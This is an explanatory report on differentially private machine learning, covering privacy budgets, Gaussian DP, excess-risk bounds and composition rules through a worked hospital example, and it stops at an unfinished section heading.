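# Splitting the Data or Splitting the Privacy Budget in Differentially Private Learning

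## What is a privacy budget, and why must a learner divide something?

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing any one record changes the probabilities of a randomized computation's outputs on personal data only slightly. Google, Apple, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau have adopted it, and researchers use it to train machine-learning models on sensitive data such as medical records.

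Removing names from a dataset does not reliably protect the people in it. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, recall that reporters re-identified people in search logs that AOL had released, and that researchers did the same with Netflix film ratings. Researchers have also shown that summary statistics published from genetic studies can reveal who took part. Dwork (2022), in *Differential privacy*, states as a general law that overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy completely.

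A privacy budget is the limit a data holder sets on the total privacy loss from everything it releases from a dataset. A learner, an algorithm that fits a model to data, often needs the dataset for several steps, such as training a model and then correcting its confidence. The learner must divide either the records or the budget between these steps, and either division reduces accuracy.

### The guarantee in two forms

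Both forms of the guarantee compare neighbouring datasets. Two datasets are neighbours if adding or removing a single record turns one into the other. Some authors, including Dong and colleagues, instead replace one record with another. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) warn in *How to DP-fy ML*, a practical guide from Google, that the same privacy parameter then gives a guarantee roughly twice as strong, so comparing privacy parameters across papers needs care.

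The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If each hospital admission is its own record, the guarantee covers one admission, and a patient with many admissions gets far weaker protection. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a case where one user contributes up to 20 examples, so a privacy parameter of 2 per example becomes 40 per user. From here on, each patient has exactly one record.

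The older and more common form is (ε, δ)-DP. A randomised algorithm M satisfies it if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set E of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

This means no outcome can be much more likely with a given patient in the data than without that patient. At ε = 0.1 the factor e^ε is about 1.1, and at ε = 1 it is about 2.7. At ε = 0 and δ = 0 the output does not depend on the data, so it is perfectly private but useless. Ponomareva and colleagues report that analysts usually keep ε below 1 for simple statistics and accept values up to about 10 in deep learning.

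The small term δ allows for rare failures, and choosing it carelessly can be dangerous. Dwork gives the example of an algorithm that publishes the entire dataset with probability one in a million and otherwise publishes nothing. This algorithm satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Commonly used algorithms do not fail this way, but the usual advice is still to keep δ well below 1/n, where n is the number of records. In the worst case, each record has probability δ of exposure, so with 10,000 records and δ = 10⁻⁵, the expected number of exposed records is 0.1.

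The newer form, μ-Gaussian differential privacy (μ-GDP), starts from an attacker. Suppose the attacker knows the algorithm and every record except Alice's, sees the output, and has to decide whether Alice is in the data. The attacker can make two errors: a false alarm, or a miss. An algorithm satisfies μ-GDP if this decision is at least as hard as looking at a single number and deciding whether it came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with variance 1. If the attacker accepts a false-alarm rate of α, the miss rate β must satisfy

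β ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A small μ means that the two bell curves nearly coincide.

Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, calculated how much privacy different values of μ provide. The last column below gives the highest detection rate an attacker can achieve with a 1% false alarm rate. Blind guessing would achieve 1%.

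| μ | Equivalent ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Best detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 1.3% |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 4.4 | 9.2% |
| 1.5 | 7.1 | 20.4% |
| 2 | 10 | 37.2% |

Dong and colleagues regard μ = 0.5 as reasonably private and μ = 1 as borderline. They consider μ = 3 to give essentially no privacy, since an attacker can keep both error rates to about 7%.

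The two forms are not interchangeable in practice, because a single (ε, δ) pair leaves out much of what is known about an algorithm. In the row for μ = 1, the true ceiling on the detection rate at 1% false alarms is 9.2%, but someone who knew only that ε = 4.4 and δ = 10⁻⁵ could not rule out a rate of about 81%. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, found a similar gap for a real training run on images. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, an attacker could detect at most 61% of members, but the (ε, δ) pair alone gave a bound of 99.95%. They recommend reporting μ instead, but much of the literature still states budgets in ε, so both appear below.

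### Turning one record's influence into noise

The simplest private computation is a mean. Suppose a hospital holds n numbers between 0 and 1, one per patient, and n is public. Removing one patient or replacing one with another changes the mean by at most 1/n. The sensitivity of the mean is the largest such change over all possible datasets, so it does not depend on the numbers the hospital holds.

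The Gaussian mechanism hides a change of that size by adding normally distributed noise. To satisfy μ-GDP, the noise needs a standard deviation equal to the sensitivity divided by μ, which for the mean is 1/(nμ). The released number follows a bell curve with or without Alice in the data, and only the centre of the curve can differ. The two centres are at most 1/n apart, which is μ standard deviations, so telling the curves apart is at least as hard as the test in the definition of μ-GDP.

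With 10,000 patients and μ = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0001, which hardly matters for a number between 0 and 1. With 100 patients and the same μ, the standard deviation is 0.01.

Most real quantities have no natural upper limit. One enormous hospital bill could move the average bill by any amount, so the sensitivity is infinite and no finite amount of noise is enough. Analysts handle this by clipping, which means fixing a cap in advance and counting anything above it as equal to the cap. With a cap of $50,000, 10,000 patients and μ = 1, the noise on the average bill has a standard deviation of $5. A cap of $500,000 raises that to $50. But the lower cap introduces error by shrinking every bill above $50,000, which pulls the average down. The analyst also has to choose the cap without using the data, because setting it to the largest bill on file would reveal something about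 one patient.

Model training applies the same recipe many times over. The usual algorithm is DP-SGD, a private version of stochastic gradient descent. At each step it takes a random batch of records and computes a gradient for each one, a list of numbers that indicates how to adjust the model so as to reduce its error on that record. It then clips each gradient g to a maximum length C, using the rule

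clip(g) = g · min(1, C/‖g‖),

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. A gradient four times too long shrinks to a quarter of its size and keeps its direction. DP-SGD averages the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise scaled to C, and updates the model with the result.

### Excess risk

Noise makes a model worse, and so does a limited number of records. Excess risk measures the combined damage. Let ℓ(w, z) be the loss of a model with parameters w on a record z, for example a penalty for giving a low probability to something that then happened. Let L(w) be the average of that loss over the whole population from which the records come. If the learner returns parameters ŵ, then

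excess risk = E[L(ŵ)] − min L(w),

where the minimum runs over all models in the chosen class and the expectation covers the random draw of the records as well as the learner's own noise. This is the definition in Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2019), in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates*, who call it excess population loss.

Excess risk compares the hospital's model with the best model in the class, which may itself be mediocre. If the hospital fits a simple linear model, excess risk does not count the failings that all linear models share. Loss here means loss on new patients, so a model that fits the hospital's own records closely can still do badly. The hospital cannot compute its excess risk because it does not have data on the whole population, so theorists prove bounds on it. These bounds have one term for the error from the finite sample and one for the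 error from the privacy noise.

### Steps after training that need the records again

Once an algorithm has released a private output, anyone can compute anything from it without further privacy loss, as long as they do not go back to the data. This property is called post-processing. Rounding the noisy average bill or running a privately trained model on new patients uses none of the privacy budget. If every later step were like this, a learner would not need to divide its budget.

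Calibrating a trained model means using data to set a threshold or correction so that its stated confidence holds. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 90% probability of returning to hospital within a month, and 700 return. It may still rank patients well by risk, but a doctor who relies on the 90% figure will overestimate how many will return. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners*, found that private training makes this problem much worse, and identified gradient clipping as a major cause. On Food101, a set of food photographs, their private model at ε = 8 had an accuracy of 76% and an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.154. Their model trained without privacy had an accuracy of 82% and a gap of 0.035.

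Temperature scaling, the repair they tested, divides the model's raw scores by one number, T, before converting them into probabilities. A private version reduced the gap on Food101 to 0.054 and lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. But to choose T, an algorithm has to compare the model's probabilities with the right answers for real examples, and the model's parameters do not contain those answers. Conformal prediction, which turns a model's predictions into sets that contain the true answer with a chosen probability, also needs real records, because its threshold is calculated from the model's errors on them. Cho and Awan (2026), in *Beyond Data Splitting*, stress that the privacy protection from training does not cover this second use of the data, which needs its own noise.

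Choosing a setting raises the same difficulty. People usually choose the learning rate, the clipping length C and many other settings by training several models and keeping the best. Even one setting chosen this way can reveal whether particular records are in the data, as Papernot and Steinke (2021) showed in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*. They trained a simple classifier on 40 artificial data points, then added eight outliers to one class. With the outliers, accuracy was best when the penalty for misclassified points had a weight of about 8. Without them, raising that weight only lowered accuracy. Anyone who saw the chosen weight could therefore work out whether the outliers were in the data. The example is constructed and uses eight extra points, and Papernot and Steinke themselves describe settings as a narrow channel for leaks, but it shows that a setting chosen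 from the records should count against the privacy budget.

### One hospital, one budget

The rest of this report uses the example of a hospital that has 10,000 records, one per patient, and a privacy budget of μ = 1 for everything it releases from them. The hospital wants to train a model that predicts which patients will return within a month, and then calibrate that model.

A learner with 10,000 patient records and a privacy budget of μ = 1 could split the data, using 5,000 records to train and the other 5,000 to calibrate. Each step may then use the full budget, because no patient's record enters both steps (the rule of parallel composition). Or it could split the budget, using all 10,000 records in both steps. Each step must then run at some μ below 1, because privacy losses accumulate when steps use the same records (sequential composition).

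Splitting the data lowers n and splitting the budget lowers μ. Either change increases the noise on a mean, which has a standard deviation of 1/(nμ). A smaller n also makes the sample a poorer guide to future patients, even without privacy noise. Budget splitting, unlike data splitting, calibrates the model on the same records used to fit it, and the model's errors on those records may be smaller than its errors on new patients.

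Zhang and colleagues divided the records, using 90% for training and 10% for calibration, and ran both steps at the full budget. Cho and Awan used all the records in both steps and divided the budget. The hospital can give its patients the same overall privacy guarantee either way. It needs to know which arrangement gives lower excess risk and more reliable probabilities, and under what conditions the other would do better.

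## How does the error of a private learner depend on sample size and budget?

Bounds on excess risk have a statistical term, from the finite sample, and a privacy term, from the added noise. Both shrink as the sample grows, but the privacy term usually shrinks faster. Only the privacy term depends on the budget.

### One average, then many

Suppose the hospital wants to estimate what share of patients return within a month. Each of its n records holds a 1 (returned) or a 0, and it publishes the average of these plus Gaussian noise. The error of the published number is

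(sample average − true share) + noise.

The sample average misses the true share by a random amount with variance s²/n, where s² is the variance of a single record. The noise has standard deviation 1/(nμ), so its variance is 1/(nμ)². Both errors average out to zero and the noise does not depend on the records, so the variances simply add:

expected squared error = s²/n + 1/(nμ)².

If 20% of patients return, the standard deviation s is 0.4. With 10,000 records and μ = 1, the typical sampling error is 0.004, which is 40 times the privacy noise. With 100 records it is 0.04, or four times the noise. The two errors are equal at n = 1/(sμ)², which is about 6 records at μ = 1 and 625 at μ = 0.1. Privacy adds little error to a single average when n is well above this size.

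A model needs many numbers, and there the cost is higher. If the hospital publishes d averages, one patient's record can shift all of them at once. The list of averages then moves by up to √d times as much as a single average, so each average needs √d times as much noise. Adding up the squared noise over d averages gives a factor of d², while the squared sampling error grows only by a factor of d. Cai, Wang and Zhang (2019), in *The Cost of Privacy*, showed that the best achievable squared error under (ε, δ)-DP is of order

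σ² · ( d/n + d² log(1/δ)/(nε)² ),

where σ measures the spread of each quantity. An estimator that clips each value, averages and adds noise matches this for bounded data, and comes within a factor of log n for unbounded data with thin tails. The privacy term is the larger one when n is below roughly d log(1/δ)/ε². For 100 averages, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, that is about 1,150 records, ignoring constants.

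### Training a convex model

A loss is convex if it is bowl-shaped as a function of the model's parameters, so that every local minimum is also a global one. Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as a return to hospital, has a convex loss. Suppose the model has d parameters, no record's gradient is longer than L, and all candidate models lie within distance M of the origin. Then the best achievable excess risk is of order

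ML · ( 1/√n + √(d log(1/δ))/(nε) ).

In their 2019 paper, Bassily and colleagues showed that a version of DP-SGD achieves this. Their proof adds up four sources of error after T steps of size η:

| Source of error | Size |
|---|---|
| The model has not yet reached the minimum | M²/(2ηT) |
| Each batch is a random sample of the records | ηL²/2 |
| Privacy noise | 8ηL²T · d log(1/δ)/(nε)² |
| Loss on new patients exceeds loss on the training records | ηL²T/n |

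With η = M/(L√T), the top two rows both equal ML/(2√T), so taking more steps reduces them. But more steps also increase the privacy noise and the gap between the error on training records and the error on new patients. The gap is at most of the same order as the top two rows if T is at most about n, and the noise is if T is at most about (nε)²/(d log(1/δ)). If T is as large as both limits allow, the total error is of order ML/√T. That is ML/√n when the first limit is smaller, and ML√(d log(1/δ))/(nε) when the second is.

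The √d appears because DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter. Noise of a given size in each of d parameters has a total length of about √d times that size, while the gradient's length is at most L for any d.

The best rate known before 2019 was much worse. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Bassily, Smith and Thakurta, 2014) gave nearly optimal private algorithms for minimising the loss on the training records, but its bound for new data was of order d^(1/4)/√n when that exceeded √d/(nε). If d is about as large as n and ε is about 1, this is n^(−1/4). At n = 10,000 that is 0.1, while 1/√n is 0.01. Halving the error would then take 16 times as many records, compared with 4 times under the new rate.

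The difficulty was bounding the loss on new patients from the loss on training records. A standard method bounds the largest gap between training loss and population loss over all models in the class. For some convex problems that gap is of order √(d/n), which does not shrink if d grows in proportion to n. Bassily and colleagues instead used uniform stability. An algorithm is α-uniformly stable if replacing one training record changes its expected loss on any patient by at most α. Its expected loss on new patients then exceeds its training loss by at most α. For their algorithm, α is ηL²T/n (the last row of the table), a bound that does not contain d.

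Feldman, Koren and Talwar (2020), in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*, reached the same rate with far less computation. Their algorithms compute about n gradients, where the 2019 algorithm needed up to n^(3/2). For 10,000 records, that is about 10,000 gradients instead of up to a million. They also state the budget as ρ, the ratio of sensitivity to noise, which corresponds to μ in the Gaussian mechanism. The rate becomes 1/√n + √d/(ρn), without the log(1/δ). At ρ = 1, the privacy term is no larger than the statistical term whenever the model has no more parameters than there are records.

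### What the lower bounds rule out

Both terms are unavoidable in the worst case. The 1/√n term applies to any learner, private or not. For the privacy term, Bassily, Smith and Thakurta proved that every (ε, δ)-DP algorithm has some dataset on which its training loss exceeds the minimum by at least about √d/(nε).

Their hard cases use a linear loss and a ball of candidate models. The best model then points in the direction of the average record, so a learner that does well reveals a good estimate of d averages, one per coordinate. By Dwork's general law, accurate answers to that many questions expose individuals. An attacker can score how closely a person's record aligns with the published estimate. If the estimate is too accurate, people in the data will score noticeably higher than people outside it, which differential privacy forbids.

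This argument concerns training loss, and the 2019 paper extended it to new data. Suppose some private learner had very low excess risk on every population. If it were given n records drawn at random with replacement from any dataset, that dataset would be the population. The learner would then have very low excess loss on the dataset, which the earlier result rules out. One patient's record may be drawn several times, which weakens the privacy guarantee, but only by a factor of order log(1/δ).

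Because of the lower bounds, a better optimiser, more computing power or a different noise distribution cannot improve the rate for convex problems in general. The bounds still allow smaller constants, and faster rates on problems with helpful structure.

### The crossover

For a fixed model and a fixed δ, the rate has the form

A/√n + B/(nε),

where A and B do not depend on n or ε. Cho and Awan use this shorthand to compare dividing the records with dividing the budget. A reflects the scale of the problem, and B also includes the number of parameters. The two terms are equal when √n = B/(Aε), so the crossover is at

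n = (B/A)²/ε².

With A = 1, B = 10 and ε = 1, the crossover is at 100 records. These values are close to those in one of Feldman and colleagues' bounds, which uses ρ in place of ε. The two terms in that bound have the same constant, so B = 10A for a model with 100 parameters.

| n | Statistical term | Privacy term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.075 |
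| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.011 |

Each time the number of records quadruples, the statistical term halves and the privacy term falls to a quarter. At 100 times the sample size where the two terms are equal, the privacy term is a tenth of the statistical term.

The value of extra budget therefore depends on how the hospital's sample size compares with the crossover. Halving ε raises the total error from 0.2 to 0.3 at n = 100, but only from 0.011 to 0.012 at n = 10,000. The crossover is proportional to 1/ε², however, so at ε = 0.1 it is at 10,000 records. A hospital of that size would then have a total error of 0.02, half of it due to privacy.

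### Loss functions with a sharper minimum

A loss is strongly convex if it rises at least as fast as a parabola on moving away from the minimum. Feldman and colleagues showed that both terms are then squared, and the best rate is of order

(L²/λ) · ( 1/n + d/(ρn)² ),

where λ measures how steep the parabola is.

The squaring comes from running the learner repeatedly. The ordinary convex bound is cLDr, where c is a constant, D is the distance from the starting model to the best one, and r = 1/√n + √d/(ρn). Under strong convexity, a model with excess risk Δ lies within √(2Δ/λ) of the best model, so restarting from it gives a new excess risk of at most cL√(2Δ/λ) · r. Repeating this with fresh records each time brings Δ down to around 2c²L²r²/λ, the value at which the old and new risks are equal. About log log n rounds are enough, or four for 10,000 records.

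Estimating a single average is an example. If a model predicts one number for everybody and the loss is squared error, its excess risk is the squared distance between that number and the true mean. This is why the formula for the mean already contained the terms 1/n and 1/(nμ)².

Squaring both terms does not move the crossover, since equal numbers have equal squares, but it makes the privacy term smaller relative to the statistical term beyond that point. In the example with n = 10,000, the terms become 0.0001 and 0.000001, so the privacy term is 1% of the statistical term instead of 10%.

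Strong convexity is one case of a broader growth condition, in which the loss rises at least in proportion to the κth power of the distance from the minimum. Asi, Levy and Duchi (2021), in *Adapting to Function Difficulty and Growth Conditions in Private Optimization*, found that under this condition the privacy term is raised to the power κ/(κ − 1). This power is 5 for a loss with a very sharp minimum (κ = 5/4), 2 in the strongly convex case (κ = 2) and 1.5 at κ = 3. As κ grows, the power approaches 1, which gives the ordinary convex rate. Their algorithm requires only a lower limit on κ, not its exact value.

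Su, Hu and Wang (2021), in *Faster Rates of Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*, independently obtained the same powers for both terms, with matching lower bounds on the privacy term for κ of 2 or more. They also found a case where the privacy term dominates in large samples, instead of the usual statistical term. If the loss is strongly convex and never negative, and the best model's loss is close enough to zero, the statistical term can shrink like 1/n^τ for any τ above 1, given a large enough sample. The privacy term still shrinks like 1/n², which is slower when τ is above 2.

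### Pure differential privacy

Pure ε-DP is the guarantee with δ = 0, which allows no rare failures. It replaces √(d log(1/δ)) with d:

| Loss | (ε, δ)-DP | Pure ε-DP |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | 1/√n + √(d log(1/δ))/(nε) | 1/√n + d/(nε) |
| Strongly convex | 1/n + d log(1/δ)/(nε)² | 1/n + d²/(nε)² |

For a model with 100 parameters, 10,000 records, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the privacy term in the convex row is about 0.0034 under (ε, δ)-DP and 0.01 under pure DP. The crossover is at about 1,150 records under (ε, δ)-DP and 10,000 under pure DP.

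The two guarantees also use different algorithms. Noisy gradient descent takes many steps, and its √d rate depends on a method of adding up their privacy losses that requires δ > 0. For pure DP, Bassily, Smith and Thakurta used the exponential mechanism, which draws a model at random, with probability falling exponentially as the model's loss on the records rises. They proved a matching lower bound for training loss, so the factor d in that loss is unavoidable under pure DP.

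### What the formula leaves out

The rates above assume that no gradient is longer than L. In linear regression with squared loss, the gradient grows with the square of a patient's measurements, so extreme records can make L enormous or infinite. *Optimal Rates for Pure ε-Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails* (Lowy, 2026) assumes only that the k-th moment of the gradient length, the average of its k-th power, is finite. Under pure DP, the privacy term is then of order (d/(nε))^(1−1/k).

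Capping hospital bills shows where that exponent comes from. With a cap C, the noise is proportional to C/(nε) and the distortion is up to about 1/C^(k−1). The best cap balances the two, which makes their sum of order 1/(nε)^(1−1/k). If all moments are finite, the exponent can be close to 1, as before. If only the second moment is finite, the exponent is 1/2, so the privacy term shrinks like 1/√n, as the statistical term does, and never becomes negligible relative to it, however many records there are.

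When each of n patients contributes m independent records and the guarantee protects each patient's whole set, the best rate for bounded gradients is of order 1/√(nm) + √d/(nε√m) (Lowy, *Optimal User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization and Mean Estimation with Heavy Tails*, 2026). Doubling the number of patients halves the second term, which is the error due to privacy, while doubling the records per patient divides it only by √2.

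Feldman and colleagues prove the same rate for two algorithms, but with different constants. One bound is 10LD(1/√n + √d/(ρn)). The other multiplies the privacy term by an extra 4√3, which raises the crossover, the sample size at which the two terms are equal, by a factor of 48. For 100 parameters and ρ = 1, the crossover is 100 records under the first bound and 4,800 under the second. Both are upper bounds, so neither gives the crossover of the actual error. They can also be too loose to be useful. In the same example with n = 100, the first bound is 2LD, but the excess risk can never exceed LD when D is the largest distance between two candidate models.

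**Optimisation error.** The formula assumes that training runs long enough, with well-chosen settings, but in practice people stop early or choose a poor step size. For a strongly convex problem, the bound in *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026) has a noise term, a sample term of order 1/n, and a separate term for the loss that gradient descent has yet to remove after N steps. If that last term is the largest, more records or a bigger budget will not help much until the hospital trains for longer.

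Neural networks have non-convex losses, for which the theoretical guarantees are much weaker. Ganesh, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Private (Stochastic) Non-Convex Optimization Revisited* that the best excess risk for general non-convex losses is of order √(d/n) + d/(nε), ignoring logarithms. This bound has the same two-term form as in the convex case, but both terms are larger, and the algorithm that achieves it may need a running time exponential in the problem size.

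Their best bound for a polynomial-time algorithm is about d/(ε log n). Squaring the number of records, from 10,000 to 100 million, would only halve it. At ε = 1 and 100 parameters, it falls below 1 only when n exceeds e^100, more records than any hospital could hold. These are worst-case results. Networks trained with DP-SGD do far better in practice, but no theorem gives A and B for them, so the hospital would have to estimate both from training runs at different sample sizes and budgets.

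## What does it cost to use the same records more than once?

If the hospital trains and calibrates on all 10,000 records, an attacker sees two outputs that depend on Alice's record, and together they are stronger evidence than either alone. Composition rules bound the combined privacy loss, but some give a much larger bound than others for the same two steps. A hospital that uses a loose rule adds more noise than its guarantee requires.

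### Adding up ε

Basic composition is the simplest rule. If training satisfies (ε₁, δ₁)-DP and calibration satisfies (ε₂, δ₂)-DP, the two together satisfy (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-DP. Splitting a total budget of ε equally therefore gives each step ε/2.

The proof is short when both δs are zero. Including Alice's record multiplies the probability of any model by at most e^ε₁. Given that model, it multiplies the probability of any threshold by at most e^ε₂, so it multiplies the probability of the pair by at most e^(ε₁+ε₂). The hospital can design the calibration after looking at the model, because the second bound holds for every model.

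Over many steps, simple addition is pessimistic. The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of its probability with Alice in the data divided by its probability without her. ε caps this loss, but the loss varies from run to run and is negative whenever the output happens to be likelier without Alice. Dwork notes that for small ε the expected loss is at most about ε², far below the cap. Over many steps, positive and negative losses partly cancel. The advanced composition theorem uses this: k steps that each satisfy (ε, δ)-DP together satisfy (ε′, kδ + δ′)-DP, where

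ε′ = √(2k ln(1/δ′)) · ε + kε(e^ε − 1)

and the analyst chooses δ′. When ε is small, the total grows roughly with √k. At δ′ = 10⁻⁵, 100 steps with ε = 0.1 cost 5.85 instead of 10, and 10,000 steps with ε = 0.01 cost 5.8 instead of 100.

The theorem doesn't help with two steps, because its first term alone is 6.8ε, while simple addition gives 2ε. Hartmann, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2022) calculated in *Privacy accounting εconomics* that the sharpest known theorem of this kind improves on addition only from 35 steps onwards, when each step has ε = 0.1 and the total δ is at most 10⁻¹⁰.

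If the hospital knows only the ε of each of its two steps, even an exact calculation gives a total barely below the sum of the two. The worst possible ε-DP step is equivalent to answering one yes-or-no question about the data truthfully with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). Two such answers at ε = 0.1 are both truthful 28% of the time, and the privacy loss is then the full 0.2. The exact total at δ = 10⁻⁵ is 0.19996. To get a smaller total, the hospital has to use what it knows about the noise in each step.

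### Units that suit Gaussian noise

Rényi DP and zero-concentrated DP (zCDP) measure the whole distribution of the privacy loss instead of its cap. Both use the Rényi divergence of order α between two distributions P and Q,

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln E[(P/Q)^α],

where the expectation is over outputs drawn from Q. A larger α gives more weight to rare outputs that reveal a lot. An algorithm satisfies (α, ε)-Rényi DP if this divergence is at most ε for all neighbouring datasets, and ρ-zCDP if it is at most ρα for every α above 1. At a fixed α, the Rényi ε values of successive steps add up, and so do the ρ values. The US Census Bureau used zCDP for the 2020 census.

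The Gaussian mechanism with parameter μ has ρ = μ²/2. Two equal steps get ρ/2 each, which raises the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of √2. *Reconstruction Limits for Repeated Differentially Private Aggregates* (Zhang, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) compares zCDP with basic composition at a fixed total budget. For L releases, the noise variance grows as L² log L under basic composition and as L under zCDP. With 100 releases and a total δ of 10⁻⁵, the paper's formulas give noise with about 118 times the standard deviation of a single release under basic composition, and 10 times under zCDP.

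Gaussian DP has the simplest rule. Steps with parameters μ₁ and μ₂ together satisfy GDP with

μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂²).

The rule follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The attacker has two noisy numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in the plane. Alice's presence shifts the centre of the first by up to μ₁ and the centre of the second by up to μ₂, so it shifts the centre of the point's distribution by up to √(μ₁² + μ₂²). The noise spreads equally in all directions, so only the length of that shift matters. The rule is exact for two Gaussian mechanisms.

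Each of two equal steps therefore gets μ/√2, not μ/2. The table shows the effect for a total budget of μ = 1, which is ρ = 0.5 in zCDP and ε = 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Rule | Combined cost | Share of each equal step | Noise compared with one step that uses the whole budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | ε₁ + ε₂ and δ₁ + δ₂ | ε = 2.19, δ = 5 × 10⁻⁶ (μ ≈ 0.52) | 1.9 times |
| zCDP | ρ₁ + ρ₂ | ρ = 0.25 | 1.4 times |
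| GDP | √(μ₁² + μ₂²) | μ = 0.71 | 1.4 times |

Because the squares of the two steps' μ values add up to the square of the total, giving one step a small share of the budget barely reduces the other's. With a total of μ = 1, if training gets 0.95, calibration still has 0.31. If training gets 0.99, calibration has 0.14, which is enough to publish one count of patients with noise that has a standard deviation of about seven patients.

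The rule is also useful when the steps are not Gaussian, because Dong and colleagues proved that many small steps of any kind combine to something close to GDP. For example, ten steps of pure DP with ε = 0.316 each add up to ε = 3.16 under basic composition, but their exact trade-off between false alarms and misses differs from that of 1-GDP by less than 0.013 at every point.

### Why ε/√2 is only an approximation

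Since each step gets μ/√2, it is tempting to say that each also gets ε/√2. Cho and Awan use this shorthand in a rough comparison of the two ways of dividing. The exact relation, from Dong and colleagues, is that μ-GDP is equivalent to (ε, δ)-DP for every ε ≥ 0 with

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

At δ = 10⁻⁵, ε is 4.38 for μ = 1 and 2.94 for μ = 1/√2. Dividing 4.38 by √2 instead gives 3.10, which is about 5% too high. If the hospital ran two Gaussian steps at ε = 3.10 each, each would have μ ≈ 0.74, and together they would reach μ ≈ 1.05, or ε ≈ 4.62, which exceeds the intended 4.38. Dividing ε by √2 is accurate enough for comparing rates, but the hospital should set its noise from μ.

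Converting from zCDP to (ε, δ)-DP also gives a looser bound on ε. Under ρ-zCDP, the privacy loss exceeds ρ + t with probability at most e^(−t²/(4ρ)), which gives ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)). For ρ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the bound is 5.30, while the exact ε of the same mechanism is 4.38.

### Numerical accountants

A numerical accountant is a program that calculates the total privacy loss from the full distribution of each step's loss. The losses of successive steps add, so the distribution of the total is the convolution of the steps' distributions, which a fast Fourier transform computes quickly. Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* that these programs can reach any precision.

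For two plain Gaussian steps, an accountant gives the same answer as the GDP formula. It gives a tighter bound for DP-SGD, where each step uses a random batch that leaves out most records, which improves privacy (amplification by subsampling). Suppose a step includes Alice's record with probability 1% and adds noise that would give μ = 1 if it always included her. An attacker who accepts a 1% false-alarm rate detects her at most 1.1% of the time. Regehr and colleagues show that the smallest μ that covers this step is still 1, which would allow a detection rate of 9.2%, because for very large outputs the evidence of her presence grows as fast as it would if the step always used her record. Summarising each step by one μ before combining the steps would therefore lose nearly all the benefit of random batches.

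Other shortcuts understate the loss. In *f-Differential Privacy Filters*, Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026) warn that approximating the total of many such steps by a single Gaussian does this at realistic batch sizes. Opacus, the software library that Cho and Awan used for DP-SGD, tracks the loss in Rényi DP and converts it to (ε, δ) at the end, which gives a safe but somewhat loose bound.

### Steps on separate records

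Parallel composition lets the hospital train on one half of its records and calibrate on the other, each at the full budget. Smith, Asghar and colleagues (2021) proved in *Making the Most of Parallel Composition in Differential Privacy* that if the two steps satisfy μ₁-GDP and μ₂-GDP, together they satisfy max(μ₁, μ₂)-GDP.

The rule still holds even though calibration depends on the trained model, because Alice's record is in only one of the two halves. If it is in the training half, the calibration step never uses it, so with respect to her record that step is post-processing of the model. If it is in the calibration half, the model was trained without it, and the calibration step satisfies its own privacy guarantee whatever the model is.

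The proof requires that adding or removing Alice changes only one half. This holds if the hospital tosses a coin for each patient or assigns patients by a fixed feature of their own record, such as year of birth. It fails if the hospital sorts patients by name and puts the first 5,000 in the training half. Adding Alice then pushes another patient into the other half, so both halves change.

The rule can fail when neighbouring datasets differ by replacing a record. Guerra-Balboa, Miranda-Pascual and colleagues (2023) give a counterexample in *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions*. Publishing the exact number of records is perfectly private under replacement, since replacement never changes the total. But if the hospital divides patients into diabetics and non-diabetics and publishes the exact size of each group, replacing a diabetic with a non-diabetic changes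 both numbers, so the pair of outputs does not satisfy ε-DP for any finite ε.

The hospital can fix this by assigning records by an identifier that stays the same when the contents change. The replaced record then stays in its part and the maximum rule holds, as *Blowfish Privacy* (2013) shows for datasets of fixed size. *Composition Properties of Bayesian Differential Privacy* (2019) gives the same result for a variant of DP, even when each step uses the earlier outputs. Alternatively, the hospital can keep dividing by content and require each step to be private under adding or removing a record. A replacement then counts as one removal and one addition. If each step is ε-DP, the steps together are 2ε-DP under replacement. If each step is μ-GDP, the combined parameter is at most √2 · μ when the two changes fall in different parts, but it can reach 2μ when they fall in the same part, because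 both then affect the same step.

Parallel composition also assumes that each person appears in only one part. If a patient had an admission in each half, both steps would use that patient's data and the sequential rules would apply. *On the Choice of Databases in Differential Privacy Composition* (2022) describes an extreme case in which one person's data can alter 730 separate databases. Parallel composition then bounds the total privacy loss only by 730 times the largest ε among them.

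When steps share some but not all of their records, the privacy loss depends on the largest number of steps that use any one record. Smith and colleagues applied this to sets of census queries, each covering part of the population. Finding the largest group of overlapping queries is computationally hard, but approximations cut the noise by 36% on average and by up to 58.5%.

### Deciding the budget as one goes

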